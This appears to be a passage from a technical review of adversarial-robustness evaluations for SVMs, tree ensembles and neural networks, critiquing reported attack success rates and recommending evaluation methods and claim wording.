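| ZOO, over five difference widths | 3% | 71–83% | 68–76% | 11–21% |
| HopSkipJump | 91–92% | 87–92% | 87–92% | 89% |
| Boundary attack | 98% | 100% | 89% | 99% |
| Path-changing attack | – | 100% | – | – |

Woldeyohannes concludes that the SVM is robust to ZOO, but ZOO ran for only two iterations with a learning rate of 0.01. An Adam step changes a feature by roughly the learning rate, so no pixel could move by much more than 0.02. That may be enough to cross a tree's threshold when a dark pixel is close to it, but for an SVM it is a very small change. In the same thesis, FGSM changed the SVM's prediction for 42% of the images at ε = 0.2, so the SVM was not robust at that budget.

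The HopSkipJump and boundary attack figures are hard to interpret because the thesis doesn't report distances. They may mostly reflect whether the attack found a starting point. Woldeyohannes gave HopSkipJump only one attempt to find one. If a random image is equally likely to get any of the ten labels, it will get a wrong label about 90% of the time and a chosen target label about 10%. HopSkipJump's success rates were 87–92% without a target and 10–20% with one.

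The census results for the SVM show a similar problem. The reported precision and recall imply that the SVM labelled every record as high income after HopSkipJump and every record as low income after the boundary attack. The success rates, 86.73% for HopSkipJump and 13.26% for the boundary attack, therefore only measure how many records had the other label to begin with, not how strong the attacks are.

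FGSM also appeared to be stronger than the basic iterative method, which repeats the same step:

| Budget ε | FGSM | Basic iterative method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 42% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 42% | 45% |
| 0.4 | 91% | 45% |

The iterative method took two steps of 0.1, so it could not move a pixel by more than 0.2, and its success rate stopped rising at that budget. FGSM's identical results at 0.2 and 0.3 probably come from a rounding error. Woldeyohannes used an option that raises the perturbation size by 0.1 at a time until the attack succeeds or the size exceeds the budget. In floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 is slightly more than 0.3, so the program would have stopped at 0.2.

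### Are trees more fragile than other families?

Kantchelian and colleagues made one of the few comparisons between classifier families that includes exact distances. They trained seven models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and measured how far each of 100 test images had to move, under all four norms, before a model misclassified it. Every model classified all 100 images correctly before the attack.

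| Model | Test error | Distances |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | 1.5% | Exact |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 1.5% | Exact |
| Boosted trees | 0.25% | Exact |
| Random forest | 0.20% | Exact |
| Convex polytope machine (60 linear classifiers) | 0.20% | Exact |
| Neural network | 0.25% | Upper bounds |
| RBF SVM | 0.25% | Upper bounds |

The two tree ensembles needed the smallest changes under every norm, and Kantchelian and colleagues conclude that boosted trees are even easier to evade than neural networks. For this task, their results establish that the tree ensembles were more fragile than the three models with exact distances, but not that they were more fragile than the neural network or the RBF SVM. Kantchelian and colleagues attacked those two models with projected gradient descent, or with a greedy pixel search for L0, and a stronger attack might have found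 smaller changes than the trees needed.

The conclusion is still plausible. The SVM's γ was 0.04, so its kernel value for two images at an L2 distance of 10 is about 0.018, which is small but far from zero. Flat gradients are therefore unlikely to explain the SVM's apparent robustness, although gradient descent could have stopped at local minima. The claim that the RBF SVM was the hardest to evade has less support because it would need a lower bound for the SVM. Kantchelian and colleagues say only that it is "apparently" the hardest.

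An upper bound is sometimes enough to show that one model is less robust than another. The distances for the boosted trees hardened against L0 attacks are upper bounds too, but under L1, L2 and L∞ they were below the ordinary trees' exact distances. This proves that hardening made the trees more fragile under those norms. Under L0, the hardened trees appeared more robust than the RBF SVM, but both distances are upper bounds, so the comparison doesn't prove which model is more robust.

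A solver that stops early can usually also provide a lower bound, because it tracks the smallest distance that its remaining branches could contain. Reporting both bounds for the hardened trees would have given an interval for each image.

The ranking also depends on how each model was trained. Logistic regression was much more fragile with an L1 penalty than with an L2 penalty, even though both models are linear and had the same test error. The L1 penalty concentrates the weights on a few pixels, and a single large weight can bring a linear boundary closer to an input under the L1 norm. A large weight has the same effect in a linear SVM, which Kantchelian and colleagues didn't test.

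### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

A defence masks gradients if it makes them useless to an attacker without moving the decision boundary away from the inputs. Defensive distillation did this by saturating the softmax. Rounding the input has a similar effect.

If the defender of the toy network, g(x) = |x − 0.1| − 0.05, rounds x to the nearest multiple of 0.02 before computing g, the output becomes constant between rounding points. Its gradient there is zero, so PGD from x = 0 never moves. But the label still changes just above x = 0.05.

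An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Here the attacker can keep the rounding when computing the score but ignore it when computing the gradient. At x = 0, this gives a slope of −1. Two steps of 0.04 then take the input to 0.08, where the score is −0.03 and the label changes. The attack on the undefended network took the same two steps.

If a defence adds random noise or rotates the image by a random amount, a single gradient may point in a poor direction, so the attacker can average the gradients over many random draws. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes modules for this, covering rotation, brightness, Gaussian noise and other transformations. If the system also has a detector, the attacker has to fool the detector and the classifier at once, so the attack's objective needs a term for each.

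Several results suggest that an attack is failing because of masking, a weak setting or a bug:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one with enough reach.
- A score-based or label-only attack succeeds where a gradient attack fails.
- Robust accuracy rises as the budget grows.
- Robust accuracy stays high at a budget large enough to erase the input.

The last check is easy to run on images with pixels from 0 to 1. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model gives that image one label, so with ten equally common classes, robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. Woldeyohannes tested an attack that applies one perturbation to all images. It left the SVM with 54% accuracy at ε = 1.0, compared with 15% at ε = 0.7. Adding 1.0 to every pixel and clipping would have turned every image white, so the 54% shows that the attack failed.

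Rajhans and Khawarev ran no black-box attacks on their neural network because they consider white-box attacks strictly stronger when gradients are available. A white-box attacker is at least as strong as a black-box attacker because they can also run every black-box attack. But PGD isn't stronger than Square Attack on every model, as the L2 results on defended digit networks showed.

### AutoAttack

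AutoAttack reduces the risk of relying on one badly chosen attack. The original suite runs Auto-PGD with two losses, FAB (a minimum-distance attack related to DeepFool) and Square Attack. It counts an input as robust only if every attack fails, so adding another attack can only tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy.

Auto-PGD's second loss, the difference of logits ratio, counters the kind of masking that distillation produces. If z_y is the correct class's logit and z₍₁₎ ≥ z₍₂₎ ≥ z₍₃₎ are the three largest logits, the attacker maximises

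−(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

With logits of 10, 7 and 2, and the first class correct, the formula gives −3/8. Multiplying all the logits by 100 would make a softmax saturate but doesn't change this value. But the formula needs at least three classes, so it doesn't apply to two-class tasks such as malware or fraud detection.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox uses a different default set of attacks, which includes plain PGD and DeepFool but not FAB, so results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

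Rajhans and Khawarev credit AutoAttack with exposing inflated robustness claims across the literature, and researchers still use it as the reference for new attacks. Given the results of the attack combinations in *Adversarial Frontiers*, it is no longer the strongest choice for the compute it uses. Because it is a fixed set of attacks, it can't replace an adaptive attack on a new defence. Square Attack is the only part of it that works on a random forest.

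### Inputs that could not exist

For tabular data, an adversarial example may be a combination of values that no real input could have, such as mutually inconsistent packet and byte counts. Rajhans and Khawarev consider this less of a problem for their phishing data, because attackers build their own phishing pages and so control most of the features.

Excluding impossible inputs can increase the minimum distance but not reduce it. A lower bound computed without excluding them therefore remains valid, but an upper bound is no longer valid if it comes from an impossible input.

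Suppose the toy forest's two features are shares of a total and must add up to 0.7, as they do at (0.45, 0.25). The unrestricted minimum, an L∞ distance of 0.05, requires raising both features, which the fixed sum prevents. The attacker has to raise x₁ above 0.6 and lower x₂ below 0.1, so the minimum distance rises to 0.15.

Binary features cause a problem when a study measures the budget in standard deviations. If a share p of the values are 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is at most 0.5, so changing a 0 to a 1 takes at least two standard deviations. Rajhans and Khawarev used a budget of at most 0.3 standard deviations, so none of their attacks could turn a 0 into a 1, and any change to a binary feature produced an impossible value. They describe the phishing features as binary or three-valued, although they also say that some take a wide range of values.

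Whether such a change affects a tree depends on where the software places its thresholds. Kantchelian and colleagues note that tree packages generally use 0.5 for binary features, but that this depends on the implementation. A threshold at 0.5 is at least one standard deviation from both valid values, so a change within a budget of 0.3 can't cross it. If the software instead puts the threshold at 1 and sends smaller values left, lowering a 1 to 0.999 changes the branch. The attack would then exploit a software convention by using a value that no real input could have. Rajhans and Khawarev don't report their thresholds, so it is unclear whether this contributed to Square Attack's success on the phishing data.

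Categorical features raise a similar issue. For UNSW-NB15, Rajhans and Khawarev replaced each protocol, service and connection state with a number. These numbers have no meaningful order, so a small change may turn one protocol into an unrelated one. Woldeyohannes gave each category its own column, and FGSM then fooled the census SVM on 97.8% of records at ε = 0.1. Switching a record from one category to another requires a change of 1 in two columns, so some of these adversarial examples may contain values that no real record has, such as 0.9 for married and 0.1 for divorced.

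The benchmark *TabAttackBench* scores attacks on how often they succeed and how noticeable their changes are. An evaluation should check validity separately, because a barely noticeable change can be impossible and a large one, such as a switch from one protocol to another, may be valid. Evaluators can build the validity rules into the attack or reject invalid results afterwards. The second option is simpler but gives a weaker test, because an attack constrained by the rules might have found a valid example near a rejected one.

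### What to write and which attacks to run

The wording of a claim should depend on the evidence behind it:

| Evidence | Supported claim |
|---|---|
| A valid adversarial example at distance d | "The minimum distance is at most d." |
| An attack with a useful signal failed | "This attack, with these settings, found no adversarial example within ε." |
| An attack ran without signal | "This attack was uninformative on this model." |
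| An attack is undefined for the model | "Not applicable", never a success rate of 0% |
| A verification method succeeded at distance r | "No adversarial example exists within r." |
| An exact solver finished | "The minimum distance is d." |
| An exact solver stopped early | "The minimum distance is between these two bounds." |

"Robust accuracy is 55%" is justified only if exact or verified results establish whether the classifier is robust on each input. If the figure comes from attacks alone, the accurate claim is "robust accuracy is at most 55%".

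The smallest adequate set of attacks differs by family:

| Family | Minimum evaluation |
|---|---|
| Linear SVM | The distance formula, or an exact calculation that includes the feature limits |
| Kernel SVM | PGD on the score from several starting points, plus Square Attack or HopSkipJump |
| Neural network | PGD on a loss that doesn't saturate, with restarts and enough reach; a minimum-distance attack; Square Attack; an adaptive attack if there is a defence |
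| Single tree | A search of every leaf |
| Tree ensemble, stored trees available | The leaf-tuple attack on all inputs, an exact solver on a sample, and a verification method for lower bounds |
| Tree ensemble, scores only | Square Attack at several budgets, plus HopSkipJump from many starting points |
| Tree ensemble, labels only | HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT from many starting points, plus transfer from several substitutes |

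For linear SVMs and single trees, exact answers are so quick to compute that there is little reason to report only an approximate attack. Kernel SVMs are the hardest to make strong claims about, because the exact solvers described here don't apply to them. For ensembles, the last two rows describe what an outside attacker could do. A developer who has the stored trees should use them in the evaluation even if real attackers won't, since a black-box attack may miss adversarial examples that a more persistent attacker would find.
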